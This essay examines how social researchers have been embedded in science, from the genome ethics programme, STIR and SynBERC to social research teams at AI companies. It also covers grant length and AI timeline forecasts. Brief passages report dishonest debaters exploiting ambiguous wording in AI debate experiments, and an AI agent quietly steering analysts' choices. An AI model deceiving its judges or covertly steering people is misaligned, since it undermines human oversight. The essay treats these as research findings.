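Most of this money went to academics who applied for grants to study topics such as genetic privacy, insurance and testing. Researchers in the field have since produced thousands of articles, books and other materials. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, summarises Rabinow and Bennett's objection that the programme operated independently and "downstream" of the science, where it could study consequences but not the choices that led to them. In 2000 the programme's own advisers recommended more collaboration with genome scientists, some of whom were still "indifferent or even hostile". In 2005 another group of advisers listed integration with genome research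 as a persistent challenge.

But the programme did affect science. Dolan and colleagues credit this research with better consent forms for genetic studies and with NIH rules on sharing genomic data. They say it also contributed to a 2008 American law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against gene patents. They list no changes to the sequencing itself. They work in the field they are assessing, and laws have many causes, so the research's influence may be smaller than they suggest.

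The programme also had a working group that developed policy proposals, and the group's independence became a problem. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it wasn't a free-standing commission. An outside evaluation then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and other committees took over parts of the group's work.

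Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought 5% was absurdly little and suggested splitting the money equally between sequencing and research on its social consequences. That would have paid for many more studies, but it wouldn't have given the social researchers a say in the laboratory.

### Fisher's decision protocol

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University tried to influence laboratory decisions directly. He developed a method over 33 months with one laboratory, then tested a shorter version in a project called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Each STIR study was meant to last 12 weeks. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes two of these studies, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and at Arizona State. Schuurbiers worked closely with four doctoral students in molecular biology and spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the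 laboratory. A comparison group of four other students gave only the opening and closing interviews.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The social researcher interviews the scientist about the project's goals, who makes decisions and how the work relates to society.
2. The social researcher watches experiments and attends laboratory meetings to find decisions as they come up.
3. The two discuss a decision using four headings: the *opportunity* (what there is to decide), the *considerations* that matter, the *alternatives* and the *outcome*.
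4. The social researcher draws a diagram of how the project's decisions connect, and the scientist corrects it.
5. They repeat this with new decisions until a final interview.

One student in Delft had to choose between a human gene and a mouse gene to insert into a microorganism. He and his supervisors had discussed technical points, such as how well each gene's product would work. In a protocol meeting, he also said he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. He had already chosen the mouse gene, so the conversation didn't change his decision, but it brought out a consideration he hadn't discussed with his supervisors.

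The method is based on the idea that social and ethical considerations already influence technical decisions without anyone noticing. According to *Sociotechnical integration research*, a short description of the project, scientists first come to recognise these influences and then take them into account deliberately.

In a final report to the National Science Foundation (NSF), Fisher described 30 studies in 13 countries. In 93% of them, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently. In 83% they deliberated more about values, and in 66% they changed a procedure or the direction of their research. The social researchers were free to decide how much to use the protocol, and Fisher's percentages imply the following counts:

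| Use of the protocol to structure the work | Studies | Studies with a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

If the 20 studies with changes had been spread at random over all 30, the chance that none would fall among the eight without the protocol is

$$\frac{\binom{22}{20}}{\binom{30}{20}} = \frac{231}{30{,}045{,}015}$$

or about 1 in 130,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the protocol may still not be the cause. The social researchers may have used it mainly in laboratories that welcomed them. It also makes them write down decisions and alternatives, so they were more likely to notice and record a change. And Fisher was assessing his own method.

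*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) gives examples of what changed in laboratories where social researchers worked. One engineer dismissed a conversation about the disposal of nanomaterials as "a waste of time", but soon stopped throwing them out with ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous. Another, who was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, had found nothing when testing the wet cycle. He switched to the dry cycle and got much more revealing results. Schuurbiers pointed out at a meeting in one of the laboratories he studied that people who wore gloves against a harmful chemical were opening cupboards with their gloves still on. The group argued about its safety rules, and a few days later several members had started wearing laboratory coats again.

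These changes are mostly improvements in safety or efficiency. No laboratory in the examples abandoned a line of research because of its possible effects on society. The scientists could ignore any suggestion, and many had limited authority. When Schuurbiers proposed a different experiment to one doctoral student, the student replied that his supervisor had decided to do it this way. A year and a half after Schuurbiers's second study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought the ones that lasted were those that fitted a student's own research motivations.

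An AI company could try the same protocol when an engineer decides whether to train a chatbot on users' ratings. The engineer might consider only the cost and quantity of the data. An embedded psychologist could point to Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, and suggest asking some users to rate their conversations again a month later.

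### What went wrong at SynBERC

SynBERC, the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, was a much larger experiment in embedding. Its scientists came from five American universities and wanted to build organisms from standard parts, roughly as engineers build circuits. Because the NSF also required the centre to study ethics and security, SynBERC opened in 2006 with Human Practices as one of its four research areas, led by Rabinow.

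Rabinow and Bennett wanted anthropologists, ethicists and biologists to work on the same problems from the start, to avoid the separation they criticised in the genome programme. Together they would keep asking whether the science helped people to "flourish", meaning to live a good life in a broad sense. Balmer and Bulpin, who reviewed Rabinow and Bennett's later book about SynBERC, say the two aimed for a significant, if not complete, change in how scientists see themselves and their work.

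The collaboration had collapsed by 2011. *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), on the campaign site GMWatch, reproduces a *New York Times* article by Jennifer Gollan that quotes both sides. Rabinow said the centre had largely ignored his practical proposals for improving security and preparing for disasters. He worried that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble a deadly virus from them. He said the scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to society.

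SynBERC's director, the chemical engineer Jay Keasling, said that Rabinow had neither communicated what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, complained that Rabinow had never written a practical handbook that scientists or partner companies could understand. The companies had also wanted advice on how to talk to the public after an accident, but Rabinow didn't consider that his responsibility. On the risks, SynBERC said it used the same kinds of DNA and proteins as biologists had since the 1970s, and Keasling called the idea of a terrorist ordering custom sequences "kind of far-fetched".

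The NSF's assessment supported some of the scientists' complaints. In March 2010 it described parts of the security research as "primarily observational" and called for new leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, took over. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left.

Costa's explanation, that the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead while he was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm, is plausible. Balmer and Bulpin also note that others at SynBERC still had the genome programme's model in mind, in which social researchers study the implications of finished science. A handbook would have suited that model, but Rabinow and Bennett wanted to change how the science was done. Rabinow and Bennett's writing probably didn't help. Even Balmer and Bulpin, who admire their ideas, found their book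 difficult, and some synthetic biologists thought it was deliberately obscure.

The effort was also one-sided. In a German review of the book, Bundschuh writes that everyone expected the social researchers to learn the biology, but nobody expected the biologists to learn any social science. The centre had about $23.3 million from the NSF, and Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3% as much.

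One of the students who resigned, Anthony Stavrianakis, had also done STIR studies in American and Swiss synthetic biology laboratories. A scientist there who was at first wary of talk about ethics later told him she could imagine situations in which ethics and natural science "work well together". This is only one remark, but it suggests that the arrangement at SynBERC caused some of the trouble, since the same researcher had a very different experience elsewhere in the field.

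SynBERC ran for its full ten years. Its successor organisation, EBRC (2019), credits the centre's Policy & Practices group with leading examples of responsible work, so the centre continued social research after Rabinow left.

### Timing, authority and money

The three projects differed in when social researchers took part, who could act on their findings and who paid them:

| Project | Timing | Who could act | Source of the money |
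|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics programme | During sequencing, but mostly about later uses | Lawmakers, courts and agencies | The genome project's budget |
| STIR | During everyday laboratory decisions | The scientists taking part | A separate NSF grant |
| SynBERC | From the start of the centre | The centre's leaders | The centre's NSF grant |

Early involvement evidently wasn't enough, since SynBERC's anthropologists were there from the beginning. In STIR, the scientist who heard a suggestion could often act on it the same week. Rabinow needed the centre's leaders to adopt his recommendations but couldn't make them. He also asked for much more, since new security rules might slow down several laboratories, while a scientist gives up nothing by putting on a laboratory coat.

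Separate funding probably also helped STIR. The social researchers weren't paid from the laboratories' budgets, so they didn't compete with the scientists for money and could ask awkward questions without risking their salaries. At SynBERC and in the genome programme, the people who controlled the money also led or sponsored the science. But separate funding doesn't give social researchers authority, and laboratories may welcome visitors without authority mainly because they can ignore them.

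Three projects are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, and many failures may have gone unreported. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, which draws on more than 48 researcher-years of contact between social researchers and synthetic biologists, notes that little has been published about the everyday struggles of such work.

### The call for social scientists in AI safety

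In 2019 two OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, asked for social scientists to join AI safety research. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, they announced that the company was hiring social scientists full time. They argued that anyone who trains AI to do what people want has to know how people reason and where their judgement fails. They said these questions "can only be answered by experiment" (quoted in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*), and that researchers shouldn't wait for machine learning to become good enough to run the experiments.

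The main example in *AI safety needs social scientists* (Askell, 2019) is debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges who is right. The method works only if honest arguments tend to win. In 2019 AI systems couldn't argue well enough to test this, so the paper proposed that people argue in their place. If human judges often fell for the dishonest side, engineers could change the rules before building anything.

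This is a good shared problem, because the psychologist needs a training method to test and the engineer needs to know how the judges behave. OpenAI ran debates between people, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at the company, reported that dishonest debaters had exploited ambiguous wording. The team had added a form of cross-examination to stop them, so experiments with people had changed a technical method, as Irving and Askell had hoped. They later found a harder problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that the honest one can't find the mistake.

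Despite its broad title, the paper asked mainly for people who could run experiments on human judgement. An economist or a political scientist who studies how governments respond to automation would have had little to do in this research.

Irving moved to Google DeepMind and later to the UK AI Security Institute, and Askell moved to Anthropic. At DeepMind, Irving helped develop Sparrow, a research chatbot that the company described in a 2022 paper. Its developers trained it to follow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. The political philosopher Iason Gabriel was one of the paper's many authors, and the rules drew on earlier research into the harms of language models. Social research therefore influenced the training of at least one model, though DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product.

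### Social research at Anthropic

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team began with Deep Ganguli, who had directed research at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. According to Index.vn's *Anthropic's nine-member AI safety team tasked with guarding against risks*, he joined Anthropic because he expected AI to cause major social change within five years. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists 25 posts by the team and 26 by the company's economists, compared with 51 on alignment.

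The team has studied disempowerment in Claude conversations. Anthropic has also run experiments on human judgement. In one, listed as related work in its *Investigating vault particles with Claude*, 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. For each key decision, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts mostly followed the agent, and few later named it as a reason for their choices. This finding is relevant to a company that relies on human experts to check its AI systems.

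The clearest documented effect of the team's research is on monitoring. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a press profile, describes how the team checked Anthropic's safety systems using Clio, a tool for analysing how people use Claude. The team found sexually explicit stories and a network of bots writing spam, both of which the automated filters had missed. Anthropic then stepped up its detection of such misuse.

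The evidence about training is weaker. Anthropic (2026) described its study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance as part of "a loop we're working to close" between research on societal impacts and model training. That is a statement of intent and doesn't identify a finding that changed a model.

Anthropic has also moved its economists into the Anthropic Institute, whose new staff include the economist Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia. It hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect the economic research to model training and development. Her role includes getting findings to engineers, a task nobody clearly had in the genome programme, but it does not necessarily require engineers to respond.

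### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published large studies of how people use ChatGPT, as well as the research on freelance work with Upwork. In 2025 it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 outside mental health clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, and that inadequate answers had fallen by at least 65%. This was mostly consulting, since the company chose the problem and the clinicians helped write and assess answers. Consulting can evidently change how a model is trained when the company already knows what it wants to fix.

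OpenAI's internal teams have been less stable. In October 2024 the company broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's economists moved to a group under the new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Miles Brundage, the team's leader, left the company. His reasons included limits on what he could publish and a wish to be more independent.

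Google DeepMind's social research includes a long report on the ethics of AI assistants and experiments in which AI helped groups find common ground on political questions. In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its general research division into DeepMind, to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. The reasoning is the same as for embedding, but the move alone doesn't show that the teams take part in engineers' daily decisions.

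Social researchers' effects on release decisions are harder to document than their effects on monitoring or training. A company may delay a model for several reasons and announce none of them, so a short public record is weak evidence that social researchers have no influence. A company could settle the question by publishing its researchers' recommendations before a release along with its response to each.

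### Access and independence

Companies justify doing this research themselves by citing their access to information that outsiders lack. Anthropic says its institute will study AI's effects from its "position within a frontier lab" and publish the results, so that governments and others can make better decisions. It also hopes to give early warning of large changes in the labour market. The argument for access is strong, because an outside economist can't count how many people use a chatbot to do their accounts, and a survey would partly measure what people remember or are willing to admit.

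Critics doubt that employees can be neutral about their employer's product. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that companies have "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust, and that people trust these companies too readily because they employ the best scientists. Bo and colleagues add that company papers tend to be cited more than academic ones, so a company's choice of questions can influence the whole field. Companies and non-profits often lack the formal ethics review that universities require. Two interviewees mentioned Facebook's 2014 experiment on users' emotions as a warning.

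*Wired* reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI and told colleagues that its economics team was drifting from research towards advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption.

A company's published research can mislead even if every study is sound. Suppose a company completes 20 studies, half of which favour it. If it publishes all 10 favourable studies and 5 of the others, two thirds of its published studies will favour it. Anthropic has published some awkward results, such as the failures of its own filters, so it doesn't suppress everything unfavourable. But outsiders can't tell how many studies they haven't seen. Registering each study publicly before it begins would help them find out.

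Outside researchers could also use the company's data. In 2026 Anthropic tried this with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). According to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a post by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, the outside groups chose the questions and each group's study covered about 250,000 conversations. A system inside Anthropic analysed the text and released only totals and other combined results.

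This arrangement protects users' privacy and lets outside researchers choose the questions. But the researchers can't read the conversations to check whether the system has sorted them correctly, and Anthropic chose which groups could take part. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits act as intermediaries between companies and academics. They could choose the researchers and have their own staff check a sample of the conversations under strict confidentiality.

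STIR suggests a way to have an outsider present when engineers decide how to train a model. A public funder could pay a social researcher to spend several months with a training team, so the researcher's salary wouldn't depend on keeping quiet. The contract would let the company remove trade secrets from the results but not unwelcome findings. The company would also have to accept that the researcher might publish a recommendation it had rejected, and many companies would probably refuse.

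## Long funding and the time that integration takes

A researcher embedded in a laboratory can influence a decision within weeks, but joint research usually takes much longer to produce results. In the example of the benefits agency that hands decisions to AI agents, the engineer and the political scientist have to agree on what counts as a delegated decision before they can collect data. Each must also learn enough of the other's methods to judge them. They may disagree about how much evidence is enough, because the engineer is used to running thousands of test cases overnight, while the political scientist may have only one observation a year from each of twelve agencies.

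A team does most of this coordination work at the start, so the length of its grant matters. A one-year grant may run out after the team has learned to work together but before it has produced any joint research.

Social research can also be slower in its own right. Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, examined 27,016 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Five years after the start, 4.6% of the behavioural and social science grants had produced no paper, compared with 2.4% of all the grants. Both figures are small, but a funder that counts papers early may find that a team's social researchers have published less for reasons unrelated to the collaboration.

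### Six tobacco research centres

The best measurement of the early lag comes from American research on smoking. Hall, Stokols and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Value of Team Science*, studied six transdisciplinary centres that the National Cancer Institute funded continuously from 1999 to 2009. The centres ran 39 main projects, 33 for five years and six for ten. They also had to train investigators, pay for pilot studies, share administrative and statistical staff, and collaborate with each other.

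The researchers compared the centres with two groups of ordinary NIH tobacco research grants. One group had 39 grants that matched the centres' projects in length and timing, and the other had 21 grants that each ran for ten years.

| Papers published | Centres | Matched grants | Ten-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In year 2 | 6 | 9 | 28 |
| In year 3 | 31 | 15 | 21 |
| In all 10 years | 579 | 251 | 359 |

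In the third year, the centres overtook the matched grants in total papers published (39 against 28), and by the fifth they had overtaken the ten-year grants (161 against 128). The centres' papers had more co-authors on average and appeared in journals of about the same standing.

The length of the lag therefore depends on the comparison. After two years the centres had published 8 papers and the matched grants 13, so new projects without a centre were slow too. Only the ten-year grants were far ahead, and they may be an unusually productive group, because reviewers tend to renew grants that have already produced papers. One investigator held two of the 21 ten-year grants and published 8.8 papers a year on one and 6.3 on the other. Without those two, the group's average falls from 1.70 papers a year per grant to 1.09.

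The centres were also a selected group, since the programme eventually supported eight and the study followed only the six that kept their funding for the whole decade.

The centres' later lead is also smaller when measured per project. Their main projects published an average of 1.66 papers a year, about the same as the ten-year grants. Over roughly 225 project-years, that makes about 370 papers. The centres' other 200 or so papers must have come from the pilot studies, the shared staff and the work between centres. The centres received extra money for all of these, and the study did not measure papers per dollar.

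Some of the gap may come from how papers were counted. Hall and colleagues traced papers through the grant numbers that authors acknowledged, and authors sometimes forget to include them. Ten of the 39 matched grants apparently produced no publications, about ten times the rate that Riley and colleagues found in their larger and later sample. The centres had to present their progress twice a year, so their staff may have remembered to acknowledge their grants more often.

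The researchers attribute the slow start to the work of setting up training programmes, data-sharing rules and a common language. Data from the centres' first three years also show problems with conflicts, unproductive meetings and staff turnover. The centres also employed more junior investigators than the other groups. Two researchers who start a project on AI risk don't need an administrative office, so their lag could be shorter, but they probably have less in common at first than people who all study smoking.

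### Do reviewers mark interdisciplinary proposals down?

A mixed team may also wait longer for its first grant. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and give each chosen field a percentage. The researchers turned these percentages into a score $d$ between 0 and 1, using a measure that ecologists use for biodiversity. A proposal scores higher if it divides its work evenly between fields and if those fields are far apart. The chance of funding fell as the score rose:

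$$\text{chance of funding} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,1.355+0.403\,d}}$$

This gives a chance of funding of 20.5% for a proposal in a single field and 14.7% for one with the highest possible interdisciplinarity score. A team that applied once a year, with the same chance each time, would need about five attempts on average in the first case and about seven in the second. The penalty could therefore delay the most interdisciplinary proposals by about two years before the early lag begins.

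The pattern held in nearly all fields, even after the researchers accounted for the type of university. However, it concerns ideas more than teams, since one person can propose a very interdisciplinary project, and the number of lead investigators had almost no connection with the score. Bromham and colleagues mention the common belief that panels lack the expertise to judge such proposals, but add that the proposals may differ in quality. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

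A later European study found a different result. Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, summarises research with Jef Vlegels and Mattia Cattaneo on COST, a programme that pays for international research networks. COST has no disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, and the programme looks for reviewers with matching expertise. Under this system, how interdisciplinary a proposal was had no effect on its score.

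The contrast with Australia suggests that the penalty depends partly on how funders organise reviews. But a programme meant to connect people may attract reviewers who like breadth, and Seeber leaves open whether the result would hold for grants to small teams.

Panels may not be the whole problem either. The German Research Foundation (DFG) relies on 48 boards, each responsible for a group of subjects. DFG's *Crossing Borders* (2016) covers about 20,000 proposals from 2005 to 2010 and reports no clear, stable link between a proposal's success and having reviewers from different fields. This is weaker evidence, because DFG identified interdisciplinary proposals by their reviewers' fields rather than by their content. An ordinary chemistry project would count as interdisciplinary if one of its two reviewers was a physicist.

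British data are even more encouraging for people who persist. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) used records of 44,419 grants from the seven UK research councils, each of which covers a group of disciplines. They matched 709 scientists who had won money from at least two councils with 709 who had similar records but funding from only one. The first group went on to win more and larger grants. In a separate comparison, the researchers found that such scientists received fewer citations in the first five years after publication, and they call them "late bloomers".

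Everyone in that sample had won grants. The study had no data on rejected proposals, so it leaves out scientists whose interdisciplinary bids all failed. Both results can therefore be true. Crossing fields may lower each application's chance of success and still benefit the scientists who win funding.

The UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), set up a pilot scheme for research that crosses the boundaries between its research councils, with a pool of assessors trained to judge such work. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot funded 68 projects in two rounds, including one on children's agency in a world shaped by AI. UKRI calls the pilot "highly effective", but it helped to write the evaluation, and it is too early to know what the projects will find. UKRI won't continue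 the scheme in its current form, so for now a team that needs a second grant can't return to the same assessors. It has asked a group to recommend which of the pilot's methods to use in its other grants.

### Evidence on long grants in general

No experiment seems to have compared the effects of long and short grants on mixed teams. The best-known evidence on grant length concerns individual biomedical scientists. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerated early failure and judged scientists over a long period. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, committed scientists to results in advance, and were hard to renew after a failure.

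The institute's investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions. The study compared each group's work before and after the funding started, which controls for many lasting differences in talent. But the institute's selectors may have recognised promise that a publication record doesn't show. Its investigators also got freedom and prestige as well as time, so the study can't isolate the effect of a longer grant.

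Tolerance of early failure probably matters more for a mixed team than for a single laboratory, because it is hard to tell whether a mixed team is failing or still learning. At the end of their second year, the six large tobacco centres had 8 papers between them, and a funder could easily have closed the programme.

Funders can still check on a project during a long grant. The tobacco centres had site visits and a formal review halfway through. An early review of an AI project could look for signs of integration rather than assess its papers.

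### When a joint team catches up

An example with invented figures shows how the lag and the grant length interact. Suppose a technical group and a social group produce a combined 10 units of useful research a year when they work separately. As a joint team, they produce 4 a year for two years while they learn to work together, and then 14 a year.

| Years | Separate groups | Joint team |
|---|---|---|
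| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 22 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 |

The totals are equal after five years. More generally, if the separate groups produce $s$ a year and the joint team produces $a$ a year during a lag of $L$ years and $b$ afterwards, the joint team catches up after

$$T = L\,\frac{b-a}{b-s}$$

years. With the figures above, every year of lag adds two and a half years to the wait. A one-year lag means catching up after 2.5 years, and a three-year lag means 7.5. The later gain matters just as much. If the joint team reached only 12 units a year instead of 14, a two-year lag would take eight years to recover.

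Faster tools don't necessarily shorten the wait. If AI doubled all three rates but people still needed two years to understand each other, the totals would still be equal after five years. The wait becomes shorter only if AI reduces those two years or helps joint teams more than separate ones.

The example treats all research as interchangeable, which undervalues joint work on a shared problem, because the separate groups' 10 units a year will answer other questions. A funder that needs an answer to the shared problem may reasonably pay for the joint team even if its output never catches up. The arithmetic is more useful for work that each side could do alone.

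### What AI risk programmes offer

Programmes that fund research on AI's risks and effects on society differ enormously in length:

| Programme | Length | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 years from 2016 | £10 million | One centre, spread over several universities |
| Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) | 6 years from 2022 | About £16 million | Many fellowships and projects that connect the arts and humanities with AI |
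| Systemic AI safety grants | 12 months | Up to £200,000 each | Exploratory projects on protecting society from AI risks |
| The Alignment Project | 6 to 24 months recommended | £50,000 to £1 million each | Research on preventing dangerous actions by AI systems |

The two long programmes last long enough for the joint team in the example to catch up, but BRAID divides its money among projects that are mostly much shorter than the programme. A centre with a ten-year grant can keep an engineer and a philosopher in the same building through a slow start. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, began with a philanthropic endowment of $15 million. An endowment could let a funder promise renewals without waiting for a government budget, although it doesn't make any single grant longer.

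The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the two shorter programmes. It designed the systemic grants as a first step. The call, AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, offered a year of seed money, and AISI's answers to applicants' questions, also titled *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), mention a second phase with larger grants. In the first phase, AISI mainly aimed to find promising directions for those grants and to form a shared understanding of the subject. Grant holders had to attend regular meetings and present unfinished work. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives an initial budget of £4 million for about 20 projects, due to rise to £8.5 million.

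The cost rules suited some mixed teams better than others. Up to 30% of a systemic grant could go to partners abroad. When a team hired another organisation for part of the work, the grant normally covered 80% of the full cost, including overheads. A computer science department that commissioned a £50,000 survey would normally have to find £10,000 elsewhere. That could discourage engineers from commissioning social research they can't do themselves.

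The problem with the Alignment Project is its speed. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) puts the round's total funding at £15 million and recommends only four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly. Several applicants asked how they could hire anyone when projects were supposed to start within two weeks of a decision in November. A professor who first has to find a sociologist can't start that quickly, unlike one who already has staff available.

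AI researchers already report having too little time and money for studies with people, and a six-month grant may run out before an ethics board approves the interviews. By the example's figures, a joint team would still be behind rival teams that work separately at the end of any grant from either AISI programme. That may be acceptable for a seed grant if a longer one follows.

### If there may not be five years

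Some forecasters think AI will change research completely before a new team could catch up. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when a company will have a superhuman AI researcher. This means, roughly, AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a company to reach this point in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

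Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Several simple extrapolations then date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that these would overturn the main conclusion.

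The group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, he gave a superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters made these revisions in response to new evidence, which isn't a fault, but a funder can't redesign a five-year programme every quarter.

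The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

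The break-even example can include this uncertainty. Let $q$ be the chance, each year, that the team's research is still useful a year later. If the team could otherwise continue indefinitely, joint work has the higher expected total when

$$q^L > \frac{s-a}{b-a}$$

With the earlier figures, the right-hand side is 0.6. For a two-year lag, $q$ must be above 77%, so joint work is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of becoming obsolete is below about 23%. The limit is 40% for a one-year lag and about 16% for a three-year lag.

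If a superhuman AI researcher made the work useless, even a one-year lag would be too long under the AI Futures Project's forecast. It would probably be too long under Mowshowitz's estimate as well, but only narrowly. A funder who puts the yearly risk at 10% should accept all three lags.

Such an AI probably wouldn't make research on institutions useless, though. Automated AI research wouldn't by itself reveal whether a benefits agency still listens to complaints. A study of how one model behaves may be worthless a year later, but records of how agencies treated people before they delegated most decisions to AI could become more valuable, because nobody can collect them later. AI might eventually analyse those records better than any mixed team, but the records would still have to exist, and persuading an agency to open its files takes human time.

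Forecasts of short timelines are therefore a stronger argument against starting a new team to study current chatbots than against a joint study of institutions that begins collecting data in its first months.

### Ways to shorten the lag

The easiest way to avoid a slow start is to fund people who have already learned to work together. *Integrated clinical research ensembles*, a study of medical research teams, offers some support for this. Scientists' publication rates rose almost as soon as their teams formed. The researchers suggest that the teams had done their early learning before they were funded, while writing a competitive proposal together. Teams that win a competition may also be better to begin with. But the researchers' explanation fits the finding from university research centres that groups who had published together before lost less output when they worked across fields.

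There are few existing teams on AI risk, and funding only them would leave out most social researchers and favour the questions those teams already study. The persuasion experiments at AISI and several universities came from people who could combine model training with opinion research. A funder could ask such a team to add a political scientist who studies institutions. The new member would have to learn the team's habits, but that should take less time than building a team from strangers.

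Seed grants are slower but can create new teams. *The AGING Initiative experience* describes a research network on older people with several chronic illnesses. Its first six pilot projects led to seven applications for further grants, but after three years only two of the network's 18 published papers had come from the pilots. A seed grant therefore seems a reasonable way to prepare a larger project but a poor way to get quick answers. It also limits the loss if the forecasts are right. In the example, stopping after one year leaves the funder with 6 fewer units of research than separate work would have produced, and stopping after two years leaves 12 fewer.

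A short synthesis can help with decisions that governments will make within months. An economist and a machine-learning researcher could take the existing model of AI and public budgets, replace its assumed pace of automation with a range based on recent tests of AI agents, and report how much the deficit changes. This would take weeks and require no new data. The range would be wide, but the researchers would learn which missing number affects the result most, which would be a good subject for the longer study.

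## Arguments for keeping the research communities apart

Technical and social researchers might do better research apart, even though long grants give them time to learn to work together. Separate groups may explore more ideas, and small teams may be more original. Merging the communities could mean that social research is included only for show, or could hide disagreements that should be argued openly. Most of the evidence for these arguments comes from outside AI.

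### Separate groups explore more

Sharing results can lead a whole group of scientists to the wrong conclusion. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

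Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers get disappointing results, of a kind that has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If everyone hears about both results, even the most optimistic researcher's odds fall to

$$\frac{0.66}{0.34}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.86$$

which is a probability of 46%. Nobody now prefers the new treatment, so nobody tests it again and the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial.

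Zollman's full model repeats this process with more researchers:

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about whether the new option is better.
2. Each uses the option they currently favour and observes the results.
3. Each updates their belief using their own results and those of the researchers they are connected to.
4. They continue until everyone has abandoned the new option or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

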